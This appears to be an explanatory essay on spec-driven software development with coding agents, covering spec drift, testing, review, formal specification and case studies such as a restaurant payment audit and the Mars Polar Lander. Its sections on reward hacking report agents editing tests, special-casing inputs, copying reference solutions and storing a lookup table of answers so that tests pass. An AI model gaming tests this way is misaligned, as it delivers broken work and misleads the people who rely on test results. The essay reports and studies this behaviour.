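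A team could try this on its own specifications in an afternoon. It could ask the accountant whether California tax applies to an order marked "us-ca". The correct answer is that the specification doesn't settle it. The team could also change the threshold for the 10% discount from $5,000 to $50,000 in one copy and see if the accountant objects. If the accountant approves the altered copy, their approval of the real one is only weak evidence that it is correct.

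## Whether agents keep to the specification when nobody reads the code

Even readers who understand a specification perfectly learn nothing from it about the program unless the program follows it. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 people who work from specifications, and most reported that the specification and the code had diverged. The study gives the example of a login session that should expire after 30 minutes but lasts 60.

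If the specification called for 30 minutes and the agent built 60, that is implementation drift, and the team should correct the code. If the team later decided on 60 and changed only the code, that is spec decay, and they should correct the specification. A test of the 30-minute rule would fail in both cases, showing that the code and the specification disagree but not which is wrong. An agent told to make the program match the specification would change the code to 30 minutes, which in the second case would undo the team's decision.

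Decay is harder to catch because it can start long after anyone last compared the code with the specification. Several tools make that comparison when a change is finished, but Agarwal and colleagues could not establish that any of them keeps checking afterwards. Some interviewees had built their own checks, and one said that an agent's verification command worked about half the time. The next agent may take the outdated specification as correct. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) warns that an agent can write hundreds of lines a minute from such a specification while every test passes. The tests may have changed along with the code, in which case they expect 60 minutes too.

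An agent can also drift by doing more than it was asked. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes a scoring system in which a language model infers what the developer wanted and compares it with the finished change. The score, from 0 to 100, rises with requests that the agent did not meet and with changes that nobody requested. If an agent set the timeout to 60 minutes and added a "stay logged in" box, both errors would raise its score.

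*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026), the broadest measurement, compared 2,053 instructions from the files that teams keep for their agents with the agents' changes in public repositories. These files contain rules about how to work as well as what to build. Average compliance was 59.8%, but few instructions were near that average, because agents followed some every time and others never. Part of this split may come from instructions that applied to only one or two changes, since an instruction that applied to a single change can score only 0% or 100%. If the split is real, it is fairly good news for teams, because a rule that agents always ignore is easier to discover than one they break occasionally.

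### Passing a test without doing the task

An agent usually runs the tests, looks at what failed, and changes the code until everything passes. The tests cover only some of the cases in the specification, so the agent can sometimes pass them without writing a program that works. StrongDM's early agents did this by writing code that just returned "true". Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

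Whether agents keep to the specification is hard to measure, because an agent can pass the tests without following it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) addresses this by altering a test in existing programming tasks to contradict the written description, so that no agent can pass honestly. For example, a function should return 2 for a certain input, but the altered test requires 3. The agents had instructions to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so any pass meant that the agent had broken those instructions.

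GPT-5, then a leading model, passed 76% of the impossible tasks based on real software projects, but only 2.9% of those based on small self-contained problems. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote a special case for the tested input, or returned an object that counts as equal to anything. Making the tests read-only stopped the editing but not the other tricks. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks.

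When small problems included two contradictory tests, GPT-5 violated the description to pass them 92% of the time. That rate fell to 1% when the prompt told it to stop and explain any test that conflicted with the description. On the larger tasks, letting it hand the problem to a person cut the rate from 54% to 9%, though this helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

Newer models do better on such problems, but not in all circumstances. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. Other agents worked in teams, with a shared record of everyone's code. Of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

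One sentence was enough to lead many agents to cheat, even without a bad example. When Vaid told single agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in a team setting without that sentence and with nothing yet in the record. Rejecting cheats did not stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, cheated. Teams would do well to hide rejected code from other agents. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

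In these experiments, a program that followed the specification could never pass the tests. The same conflict arises in ordinary work when a test goes out of date. If a team shortens the timeout to 30 minutes in the specification but forgets to update an old test that expects 60, the next agent has to choose which to follow.

### What agents do on ordinary tasks

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) looked for cheating on tasks that agents could solve honestly, using the records of 3,810 successful runs on five benchmarks. One language model judged each run, and a second challenged the verdict. The team counted a violation only with evidence that the agent had knowingly used a shortcut that affected its grade. The table shows the share of passed tasks with at least one violation on SWEBench Pro, a benchmark made from real software projects.

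| Company | Earlier model | Highest rate | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

The models did not all run under the same conditions, and the latest ones passed somewhat fewer tasks, but that explains little of the fall in violations. On the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, Fable 5 had violations on 24 and Fable 5.1 on 4.

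Violation rates depend on opportunity as well as on the model. The most common violation was finding the reference solution in the project's stored history. On Terminal-Bench, which offered fewer such opportunities, the Anthropic models in the comparison all had violation rates below 5%. Copied solutions may work perfectly, so these figures don't measure how often the software was faulty. A team building something new has no reference solution for an agent to find, but it does have tests, and an agent that looks for ways around the work could exploit those.

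Luo and colleagues also tried to repair some of the tasks. Blocking the route an agent had used was not always enough, because the same answer could still be reached by another route, so they had fresh agents attempt each repaired task. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) instead plants shortcuts in 89 coding environments, so that a program can detect their use without a judge. A software team could do the same by planting a file of fake expected answers.

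Cheating is only part of the problem, since an agent can pass every test it sees with an honest but incomplete program. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 large tasks, from a 1,500-line parser to a 110,000-line operating-system core. The visible tests covered one feature at a time. The hidden tests combined the same features and, by design, added no new requirements. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

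$$\text{gap} = \text{visible tests passed} - \text{hidden tests passed}.$$

Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests. The largest gap between visible and hidden test scores was 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. One agent built a database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. It had written separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, and these parts could not work together in a single query.

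The worst case was a C compiler. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and looked up the answers. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The system chose between attempts by visible test score, so it kept the table.

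Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is too harsh because they found that deliberate exploits were rare, and the database looks more like poor engineering than a trick. The distinction makes no difference to a team that reads only test results. Adding visible tests that combined features cut the database's gap from 35 points to 9, but the C compiler's gap grew by 25. The main agents in the study used GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken, and stronger models tended to have smaller gaps.

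### Anthropic's C compiler

A different C compiler became the best-known example of software built against tests. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler has about 100,000 lines of Rust, can compile the Linux kernel, and passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

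Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the agents' environment. He writes that the tests had to be nearly perfect, "otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem". When the agents got stuck compiling the Linux kernel, he used GCC, an established compiler, as a reference. GCC compiled most of the kernel's files and Claude's compiler compiled the rest. If the resulting kernel didn't run, the fault was in the files Claude's compiler had handled.

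De Moura claims in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that this compiler "hard-codes values to satisfy the test suite". The evidence points to something milder than Codex's table of answers, though the claim sounds similar. Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, made a claim like De Moura's in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He thought that several design choices aimed at passing tests instead of solving the general problem. His example, as reposted in skybrian-links' *The Claude C compiler* (2026), is that the compiler appears not to read the system's header files, which declare the standard functions that C programs use. It seems to have built-in substitutes for the parts that its tests required.

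Carlini's account doesn't mention this, so it neither confirms nor refutes the charge. Carlini does admit to a different shortcut. Starting Linux on some processors requires a small piece of 16-bit code, and Claude's version was over 60 kilobytes, above the limit of 32. The compiler "simply cheats", Carlini writes, by calling GCC for that step. Still, a table of stored answers could not compile Linux, a database engine and the game Doom. Built-in substitutes for header files would make the compiler fail on unfamiliar programs, which would be a real fault but wouldn't mean the compiler was fake.

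Zhao and colleagues ran the compiler on 299 hidden tests of their own, and it passed 83.3%. Nearly all of the roughly 50 failures came from the 61 tests that contained invalid programs. For instance, the compiler accepted a call with three arguments to a function that takes two, although the rules of C require an error. Derek Jones, who has written commercial compilers, reports the same problem in *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (Shape of Code, 2026). He also found that the compiler's code for a standard optimisation had no effect on the programs he tried.

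C's detailed written standard includes these requirements, but the main test suite doesn't test them. It checks only that correct programs run correctly, not that incorrect ones fail. The 83.3% may be inflated, because half of the hidden tests came from that same suite. Carlini says that the agents worked without active human intervention, which casts doubt on Zhao and colleagues' claim that the case proves close human supervision doesn't prevent such gaps.

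### When one agent writes all three

In the compiler's case, people had written the test suites long before. Most of the practitioners Agarwal and colleagues studied relied mainly on tests that agents wrote. If the same agent also writes the specification and the code, all three can contain the same misunderstanding.

Suppose the photo app's product manager asks an agent to log people out after 30 minutes. The manager means 30 minutes without activity, but the agent thinks it means 30 minutes after login. It writes "A session lasts 30 minutes" in the specification and builds a program that does this. Its test logs in as Ana, moves the clock forward 31 minutes and checks that she has to log in again. The specification, program and test all agree, but the app logs Ana out after 30 minutes even if she is in the middle of writing a caption, and she loses what she has written.

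Having a second agent write the test from the specification, without seeing the code, can catch places where the program departs from the specification. If the first agent had built 60-minute sessions by mistake, it might have looked at its own code and written a test that expected 60. The second agent would expect 30, and the program would fail its test. The separation also prevents the first agent from shaping the tests to suit its program, provided that it cannot edit them. But the second agent starts from the sentence "A session lasts 30 minutes", so the program that logs Ana out while she is typing would still pass.

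Somebody has to go back to the original request to catch that mistake. A third agent could compare the request with the specification and ask what the 30 minutes should count from. But it might make the same assumption, especially if it uses the same model, since programs written by one model tend to fail in the same cases. It is safer to show the manager an example that separates the two meanings, in which Ana edits a caption 29 minutes after logging in and is still logged in two minutes later. The manager can approve this example in seconds, and the program would fail it.

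Agarwal and colleagues recommend that tools keep specification writing, coding and review separate, and that people write or approve the acceptance criteria even if agents do everything else. Most interviewees who already checked the criteria or the tests did not complain that verification was difficult, but the study cannot show that they had fewer bugs.

### What automated review catches

An automated reviewer is another separate reader that can look at every change. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimates that such a reviewer would have caught, before release, about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The company got this estimate by running its current reviewer over old changes, including the ones that had caused the incidents.

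The figure covers only bugs that had escaped the checks of the time, so it measures what the reviewer adds to those checks. Suppose engineers introduce 100 bugs, people catch 70 in review, and the other 30 cause incidents. A reviewer that catches a third of the 30 prevents ten incidents. This doesn't show how many of the 70 that people caught it would catch if they stopped reading the code. It might catch nearly all of them, since they were presumably easier to see, or it might miss a kind of mistake that people notice at once.

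Reviewers do best when the code is short and the rule is explicit. In Vaid's experiments, the reviewer let through one cheat in 172. The older models that Zhong and colleagues used as monitors caught 86 to 89% of cheating on small problems, but only 42 to 65% on tasks from real software projects.

Reviewers also need to know what the code is for. An article for O'Reilly describes a bug in Gson, a widely used Java library for reading data. Gson was supposed to reject data in which the same name appears twice, but it accepted the duplicate if the first value was empty. Years of tests and reviews had missed this. The article's author used an AI tool to work out requirements from users' old complaints, and the tool then found the bug and wrote a test to prove it. Google's developers accepted the fix. The author also built the tool, and one success doesn't show how often the method works. The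 requirement helped because, without it, a reviewer can't easily tell whether the code is meant to accept the duplicate.

### Failures that no check against the specification can find

Suppose a team had a perfect checker, which rejected every program that broke the specification. With $P(s)$ for the programs that satisfy the specification and $A$ for the programs that people would accept, the checker would still approve everything in

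$$P(s) \setminus A,$$

the programs that do what the specification requires but not what people want. Ana's 30-minute session belongs here, and so does the app whose staff cannot remove a stranger's passport.

Some of these programs break a rule that nobody wrote down. The O'Reilly article describes a web service that lets any logged-in user delete any other user's data, because no requirement reserves deletion for administrators. The code can be tidy, safe against the usual attacks and fully tested. A good reviewer might still ask about it, since most services restrict deletion, but the reviewer would be guessing what people want rather than checking the code against the specification.

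A program that was once correct can also become wrong when requirements change. If the company's insurer starts to require a 15-minute timeout and nobody updates the specification or the code, both will still set the timeout at 30 minutes, and every check of the code against the specification will still pass.

The article gives a smaller, first-hand example from Brooklyn. Claude Code took about two minutes to build an app that showed the user when to leave home for the bus. The app read the transit agency's data correctly, allowed for the walk to the stop, and predicted the arrival time exactly, but the bus was going the wrong way. The user had never told Claude which direction to travel, and only discovered the mistake at the stop.

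## Whether the specification says what people meant

The user of the bus app knew which way they wanted to travel but never told Claude. In *Intent Formalization*, Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research uses the term "intent gap" for the difference between what a person means and what a program does. One example is a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], a program could keep one copy of each number and return [1, 2, 3, 4], or drop every number that occurs more than once and return [1, 3, 4]. Language models typically write the first program, which is wrong for a user who wanted the second.

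The user could rule out the first reading with a formal specification. If $\text{count}(x)$ is the number of times $x$ occurs in the original list, Lahiri's version amounts to

$$x \in \text{result} \iff \text{count}(x) = 1.$$

A machine can check any program against this rule, but it can't check whether the rule matches the user's intent, which exists only in the user's head. Lahiri therefore concludes that only the user can say whether a specification is right. Even this rule probably needs another review, because it accepts [4, 1, 1, 3], which is out of order and repeats a number.

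The problem is much older than coding agents. According to the blogger egdaylight, Dijkstra called the step from a real-world problem to a set of requirements "The Pleasantness Problem". Sometimes users haven't yet decided what they want, and do so only when asked a question like those Dodds put to his clients.

### Lahiri's programme

Lahiri wants AI to translate informal requests into specifications that a machine can check, and calls this "intent formalization". A simple request may need only a few tests, aimed at the points a model is most likely to misread. More important code could have rules that are checked whenever the program runs, or proved to hold for every input. In the most thorough approach, a tool generates the whole program from a specification written in a special-purpose language. For example, 3DGen's agents translated published English descriptions of 20 network data formats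 into such a language, and a compiler turned the results into verified parsers.

Models can already write some useful rules. In a collection of real bugs from large Java projects, rules that models wrote from English descriptions caught only one bug in eight, but these included bugs that an established tool had missed. That tool infers rules from a program's runs, so its rules reflect what the program does, not what somebody wanted it to do.

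These drafts still need checking. Experts said the specification for finding the items that two lists share was strong, until Lahiri's completeness measure exposed its gaps. It would have accepted an empty list every time. The measure needs correct outputs to start from, and those have to come from somebody who knows what the user wants.

### How well agents translate a clear request

Researchers can measure how faithfully agents write specifications by using requests whose meaning is already settled. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) used 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. An agent received each problem in English and wrote a precondition (the input rule) and a postcondition (the output rule) in Verus, a system for verifying Rust programs. The agent could run the verifier on three sample cases and had 75 minutes and $2.50 to spend per problem.

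Hidden tests then checked whether the rules accepted everything they should and rejected everything else. Many of these tests came from "hacks", inputs that competitors devise to break each other's programs.

A simpler problem shows the possible mistakes. The program receives a sorted list and a number, and has to return the first position of that number, counting from zero, or −1 if the number isn't there.

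| Mistake in the specification | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Input rule too strict: each number must be larger than the last | It rejects the valid list [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] |
| Input rule too loose: it checks only the length of the list | It accepts the unsorted list [3, 2, 3] |
| Output rule too strict: the answer must be a position in the list | It rejects −1 when the program looks for 24 in the first list |
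| Output rule too loose: any position with the right number will do | It accepts position 3 for the number 20, which first occurs at position 1 |

If the output rule is too strict, a correct program fails its proof and somebody has to find out why. If it is too loose, the checker certifies a wrong program and nobody is alerted. An input rule that is too strict is also easy to miss, because the proof succeeds but doesn't cover some lists that users will supply. (Researchers call these properties soundness and completeness, but Lahiri and Agarwal and colleagues use the two words in opposite senses.)

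| Model | Accepted every correct case | Also rejected every incorrect case |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% |

The difference between the columns is the share of specifications whose only fault was being too loose. For GPT-5.3 Codex, that was nearly one in five. One specification accepted pairs of numbers with a common factor, although the problem forbade them. The three open-weight models at the bottom also lost many points because their specifications did not compile.

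Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3 Codex had written a faulty specification, and found that it still solved 153 of them in Python. When the model reviewed its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 faulty ones.

Newer models have replaced the leading ones in the table and would probably do better. But the test is easier than ordinary work, because a Codeforces problem carefully defines its inputs and outputs and includes examples, while a client may send two sentences and leave out the direction of the bus.

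### A restaurant's payment system

*Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026) describes an audit of software that takes payments from real customers. Dubray built the system for his own restaurant in Kirkland, Washington. Claude models wrote the payment code, and Claude agents carried out the audit.

The cash register, the card terminal and a payment processor called Finix have to agree on whether a customer has paid. The register cannot contact the terminal directly, so it checks with Finix for updates every two seconds. A customer may tap a card just as an employee cancels the payment, or a message may get lost.

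The audit took its rules from the code's own comments and mechanisms. The most important was that the system must never lose track of a successful charge:

$$\neg(\text{charged} \land \text{closed} \land \neg\text{recorded} \land \neg\text{recoverable}).$$

Here "closed" means the register shows the payment as declined or cancelled, and "recoverable" means the payment has left a record that a later search can find. A program called a model checker then explored every state that a formal model of the system could reach. The rules held on the main paths, even when messages got lost or a tap and a cancellation happened at nearly the same time. The audit found seven gaps in how the software handled other failures.

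| What happens | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Staff cancel while the register is still creating the charge | Shows the payment as cancelled, but the customer can still tap and pay |
| Finix reports a duplicate request and the follow-up check fails | Declines the payment and leaves no recovery record |
| Finix approves only part of the amount | Declines but keeps the partial charge, or in some cases marks the whole order as paid |
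| The database fails to save a recovery record | Waits forever and locks the order |
| A cancellation and its follow-up check both fail after a successful charge | Confirms the cancellation although the customer has paid |
| Two sources give different numbers for the same charge | Prefers the number that may be wrong |
| The software recovers a payment after a failure | Saves it without its number, which disables a guard against recording it twice |

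The first five gaps all occur because the software abandons a charge that may still go through and leaves no record for recovering it later. A single requirement to save a recovery record before abandoning such a charge would have covered all five. Dubray reproduced three of the gaps by running the real code against an imitation of Finix. In some of these runs, the register recorded $16.80 charges for $21.80 orders and marked the orders as paid.

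The imitation of Finix also had a fault. When Dubray sent a duplicate request to Finix's real test service, the reply gave the number of the existing charge in a different place from the one the code expected. The code meant to recover from duplicates could therefore never run, and the second gap in the table could not occur in the way the audit had predicted. The imitation put the number where the code expected it, so testing against it could not have exposed the problem.

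The audit also missed a rule that only the owner knew. An early version of the fix refunded partial charges automatically. The register has no separate refund permissions for each employee, so automatic refunds would have let every employee issue them. Dubray, as the owner, objected, and the final version leaves refunds to a person. No model checker could have found this requirement, because it concerned how he wanted to run his restaurant.

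Agents were very good at describing what the existing code did. Claude Fable 5 wrote 15 specifications from the source code, and every one correctly predicted all 101 recorded steps. *Specula* (2026) supports this finding on a larger scale. Its AI-written specifications of existing code exposed 249 bugs in 48 systems, 207 of them new, and developers had confirmed 68 of the 89 bugs reported to them. Nearly all its invariants forbid something bad from ever happening. An agent can often guess such rules without knowing much about a particular owner, but it would have more trouble guessing a rule the owner chose, such as the restaurant's refund policy.

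### Accidents in which the software did as specified

Engineers had plenty of experience with faulty specifications before AI. In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, Leveson argues that almost all software-related accidents in aerospace involved flawed requirements or misunderstandings about what the software should do. O'Reilly's *12.2 Safety requirements* describes an Airbus whose brakes failed at Warsaw. The inquiry found no errors in the braking program, but the program's specification had left out a rare situation.

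The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999 shows how such an omission can destroy a spacecraft. The most likely sequence is as follows:

1. A sensor in each of the three legs had to signal contact with the ground. The engines then had to stop within 50 milliseconds, or the lander might tip over.
2. Engineers knew that the sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded during the descent.
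3. The software requirements did not mention this false signal, so the programmers did not allow for it.
4. The program treated the signal as a landing. When it began using the sensor data at an altitude of 40 metres, it shut down the engines.
5. The lander fell and hit the surface at 22 metres per second, or about 50 miles an hour.

According to NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001), neither the software requirements nor the test plans called for a check that the software could cope with brief false signals. A more general document required protection against premature landing signals but did not explain what might cause one. The accident report speculates that a designer or reviewer who knew the reason for that requirement might have noticed what was missing.

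Nobody knows for certain that this is what happened. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* lists other causes the review board considered plausible, such as surface conditions the lander could not handle.

Some statistics also support Leveson. Lutz examined 387 software errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The errors that threatened safety came most often from written requirements that differed from what the system needed and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system.

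"Almost all" may still be too strong, even for the five accidents that Leveson studied in detail. One satellite ended up in a useless orbit because an engineer entered a wrong constant. The Mars Climate Orbiter was lost after a program supplied figures in English units. The program's developers say that the interface specification required metric units, which would make this a coding error. They also say that somebody calculated the expected test results by hand and made the same mistake, so the test passed. Dubray's imitation of Finix failed in the same way.

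### Specification errors in verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) gives a better idea of how common specification errors are when experts write the specification. The team spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified research systems, each of which makes several computers work together as one.

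They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in or around the unverified code that connects each system to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications. They found none in how the systems carried out their complicated protocols, a common source of bugs in unverified systems.

IronFleet, a system by Microsoft researchers and others, had a specification bug. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, so a server that receives "add one to the counter" twice should act on it only once. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of code to turn the protection off, and the altered program still passed verification.

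The other was in a test program for a system called Chapar. One user uploads a photo and then posts "Uploaded", and anyone who sees the post should also be able to see the photo. The test was meant to check for the photo, but it checked for the post again, so it could never fail.

Two bugs out of 16 is a small share, and the study is good evidence for formal verification. But its specifications covered well-studied technical problems, and IronFleet's users were safe because its programmers had included a protection that the specification left out. An agent working only from the specification might not include that protection, and a team that read neither the code nor the proof would have no reason to suspect it was missing.

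### Checking a specification before the code exists

The quickest way to learn which of two readings someone meant is to show them a case where the readings give different answers. Lahiri describes TiCoder, which has a model write several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which their outputs differ, and asks the user about those inputs. If the request is to find the elements that two lists share, TiCoder might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A user who says no has ruled out repeats in the result, and TiCoder discards the programs that produce them.

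In a controlled study, 15 professional developers correctly judged AI-written code 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% of the time with it. They also found the work less mentally demanding with TiCoder. This is a large improvement for a few yes-or-no answers, but the study was small and used short benchmark problems. TiCoder also has no basis for generating a question when all the candidates make the same mistake, as the six agents did when they accepted requests that used zero tokens.

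An agent can also ask the user questions. In Li and colleagues' study of freelance jobs, asking questions helped a great deal, though less than having the full requirements from the start. But the client in the study was simulated and already knew the requirements, whereas a real client may not have thought of them.

In *Why AI Coding Agents Still Need Clear Specs*, Eisele suggests having a second agent search the draft for contradictions, missing failure cases, and ways a program could meet every written criterion and still defeat the purpose. Eisele gives no measurements, but this is easy to try. The search might well turn up the question of whether staff can delete a photo of a stranger's passport, which a person would still have to answer.

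**Prototypes.** People can react to a working prototype instead of imagining the program's behaviour from a document. Agents have made prototypes easy to build, so the photo app's support staff could spend an hour handling invented complaints in one before anyone settles the rules. Eisele recommends scenarios that can run against a bare skeleton of the program, because a scenario won't run until people resolve some ambiguities. But a trial reveals only the problems that come up during it, and someone using a prototype of the restaurant's register for an hour is unlikely to cancel at exactly the wrong moment.

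Comparing separately built programs helps only if they don't share a misunderstanding. *HoldSpec* (2026) describes a formal model of card holds, the amounts that a hotel, for example, reserves on a guest's card. The model was wrong three times, and each mistake was found by running its tests against something that didn't share its assumptions. One request to the real Finix test service likewise revealed more than thousands of further runs against an imitation of it would have. *HoldSpec* itself covers only what payment companies' documentation describes, since nobody has yet run its tests against a live service.

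Once a program exists, mutation testing can expose gaps in its specification as well as in its tests. If the program still passes verification after a tool has disabled parts of it, either those parts are unnecessary or the specification is missing a requirement. Fonseca and colleagues built such a tool, which rediscovered the IronFleet problem after an average of 18 to 8,015 attempts, depending on the function. They also found a method that needs no program. They combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that a single "add one" could leave the counter at any value, which anyone can see is wrong without understanding the formal notation.

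### Why these errors stay hidden

A machine can often detect code that breaks its specification, but it may find no error if the specification itself is wrong. Eisele points out that the resulting program is hard to debug because it has passed every check. If several agents work in sequence, each may build on the mistake, and by the time a person sees the result, it looks like a large amount of consistent work.

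Deriving everything from one specification has the same drawback. In *HoldSpec*, the tests and the expected answers both come from the formal model, so each of its three mistakes made everything wrong in the same way until somebody fixed it. Each was easy to fix, because one edit corrected everything.

Even after a failure, people may look for the cause in the code rather than the requirements. Route Fifty's *Line of missing code doomed Mars spacecraft* (2000) reported that one more line would have saved the Mars Polar Lander. That is probably true, but a team that added the line without changing the requirements could lose the line in the next rewrite, which may be a week away if the team regenerates its code.

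### Who decides what is correct

Lahiri's answer, that the user decides, works well when a program affects only the person who asked for it, but less well when people disagree. In reply to the bug report, IronFleet's developers said that their definition of correct behaviour did not include protection against repeated requests, and that they had known about the omission. Fonseca and colleagues answered that people who build on such a system generally expect the protection. The developers added a comment explaining what the specification did not cover, which was a sensible compromise but helps only people who read it.

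In the restaurant, one person decides and others bear the consequences. The audit found three ways a badly timed computer crash could leave a customer charged without the system detecting it. One extra check would prevent all three. Dubray classified them as an acceptable risk because bills are small, staff are present to sort out problems in cash, and a log keeps enough detail to trace each payment. Those are reasonable grounds for an owner. A customer who cancelled a card payment, paid in cash and later found that the card had been charged too might disagree, but no customer took part in the decision.

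Leveson wants field experts to review specifications in depth. A sensor engineer could have told the lander's programmers about the false signal. But whose interests should count is not a question of expertise. The photo app's developers could be experts in storing photos and still never think of the stranger in the passport picture, who has no account and will never see the specification. Somebody on the team would have to take the stranger's side and ask what happens when the stranger complains.

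## Who writes and reads specifications in practice, and whether they help

People can take the stranger's side only if they write the specification themselves or read it with some care. Agarwal and colleagues, of Carnegie Mellon University and Google, provide the best evidence on how often people do either. They interviewed 21 people, of whom eight had released tools for spec-driven development and the other 13 used such tools or methods of their own. They also analysed 99 Reddit posts and comments, and collected 470,795 specification files from 73,030 public GitHub repositories.

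Many of those repositories hold homework, copies of templates or brief experiments, so the team based its figures on 266 of them, with 36,890 files. Each had at least ten stars from GitHub users, an open-source licence and ten or more recorded changes to its specifications. One tool, OpenSpec, accounts for 78% of the files, so the figures partly reflect how that tool works.

### How closely people read

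Nearly all the interviewees had agents draft their specifications. People supplied the intent and reviewed the drafts, and wrote specifications themselves mainly when the work was very uncertain. The table shows how many used each way of reviewing the drafts.

| Review of specifications | Tool users | Tool makers |
|---|---|---|
| Read them in full | 3 | 4 |
| Read parts or skimmed | 6 | 1 |
| Left it mainly to agents | 4 | 1 |
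| Not recorded | 0 | 2 |

People who read everything typically worked in organisations where product managers, senior engineers and others reviewed specifications together, so the workplace may explain the difference between users and makers.

Ten of the 21 interviewees approved a specification and then let agents implement it with little supervision. The specification was the main point at which a person made decisions, but only three of the ten read it in full. Three more set or checked the acceptance criteria or tests. The other four did neither, as far as the study records. The sample is small, but the interviewees had volunteered to talk about specifications, so they probably read them more carefully than most engineers do.

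Skimming a specification can be reasonable. One tool maker pointed out that the problem statement, the main decisions and the acceptance criteria matter most because they express what people want, while much of the rest is background for the agent. A person can safely skip the background if it contains no decisions, but they have to trust the agent that wrote it not to have put any there.

People also skip specifications for small tasks, bug fixes and urgent repairs. One interviewee said that for an emergency fix "there is no time for spec-driven development and the whole flow". An urgent repair that changes what the program should do leaves the specification out of date.

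### What the repositories show

An estimated 77.6% of the specifications contain implementation detail, and 58.2% devote at least a section to it. These estimates come from a language model that judged 1,000 documents and had to quote evidence for each label. Practice differs widely from the advice in both OpenSpec and Spec Kit, which is to leave such detail out. Agents wrote most of the text, so the figures don't show that people chose to include the detail. Three quarters of the specifications with implementation detail name things like classes, functions and file paths. Those names go out of date when an agent reorganises the code, even if the program behaves as before. A reader who never looks at the code will also find them hard to judge.

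Of the files with a recorded history, 98.3% have a single author. This sounds like strong evidence that people work alone, but 81.5% of all files have only one recorded commit (a saved change), and a file with one commit can have only one author. Among files that somebody changed again, the share with a second author is about

$$\frac{100 - 98.3}{100 - 81.5} = \frac{1.7}{18.5} \approx 9\%.$$

In 63% of the repositories, only one person had ever changed a specification. But the recorded author is whoever saved the file, so the figure doesn't show who wrote the words or how many people read them.

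Bots wrote 68.5% of the inline comments on specifications. People seem to comment little, since they wrote 545 comments, about one for every 68 files, and only 112 of those started a new discussion. The counts leave out colleagues who read a specification without commenting or discussed it in a meeting. Some projects also save specifications directly, without a pull request where people could comment.

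The 81.5% of files with a single commit are a poor measure of whether teams neglect specifications after writing them, because over half of all the files are OpenSpec's archived records of finished changes, which people have little reason to edit. OpenSpec also moves each record when the change is complete, and the histories in the study don't follow a file to its new location, so earlier edits aren't counted. The 6,644 OpenSpec files that describe what a system currently does are a better guide. Of these, 47% have one commit and 30% have three or more. Even these figures cannot measure spec decay, because an unedited file is out of date only if the program has changed.

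Length alone doesn't explain why people skim. The median repository has 19specifications and the median specification has 673 words, excluding OpenSpec's change records. That is roughly 13,000 words per repository, or one to two hours of reading at the speeds Monperrus assumes. Specifications for large systems are harder to read through, and some interviewees said their collections had grown like a codebase.

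### Students who let agents write the specification

Public repositories rarely show whether a person or an agent wrote a specification, but a university course in Latin America required its students to record this. *Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026) studies 18 pairs of students from this course, who had one week to build an application of at least 100,000 lines with coding agents. The students had to save each specification before the code it described, label each commit with the agent that produced it, and keep their prompts.

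Agents committed 191 of the 277 specifications (69%). Students labelled three as handwritten, and the remaining 83 had no label. At least four of those 83 also came from an agent, according to the team's own prompts.

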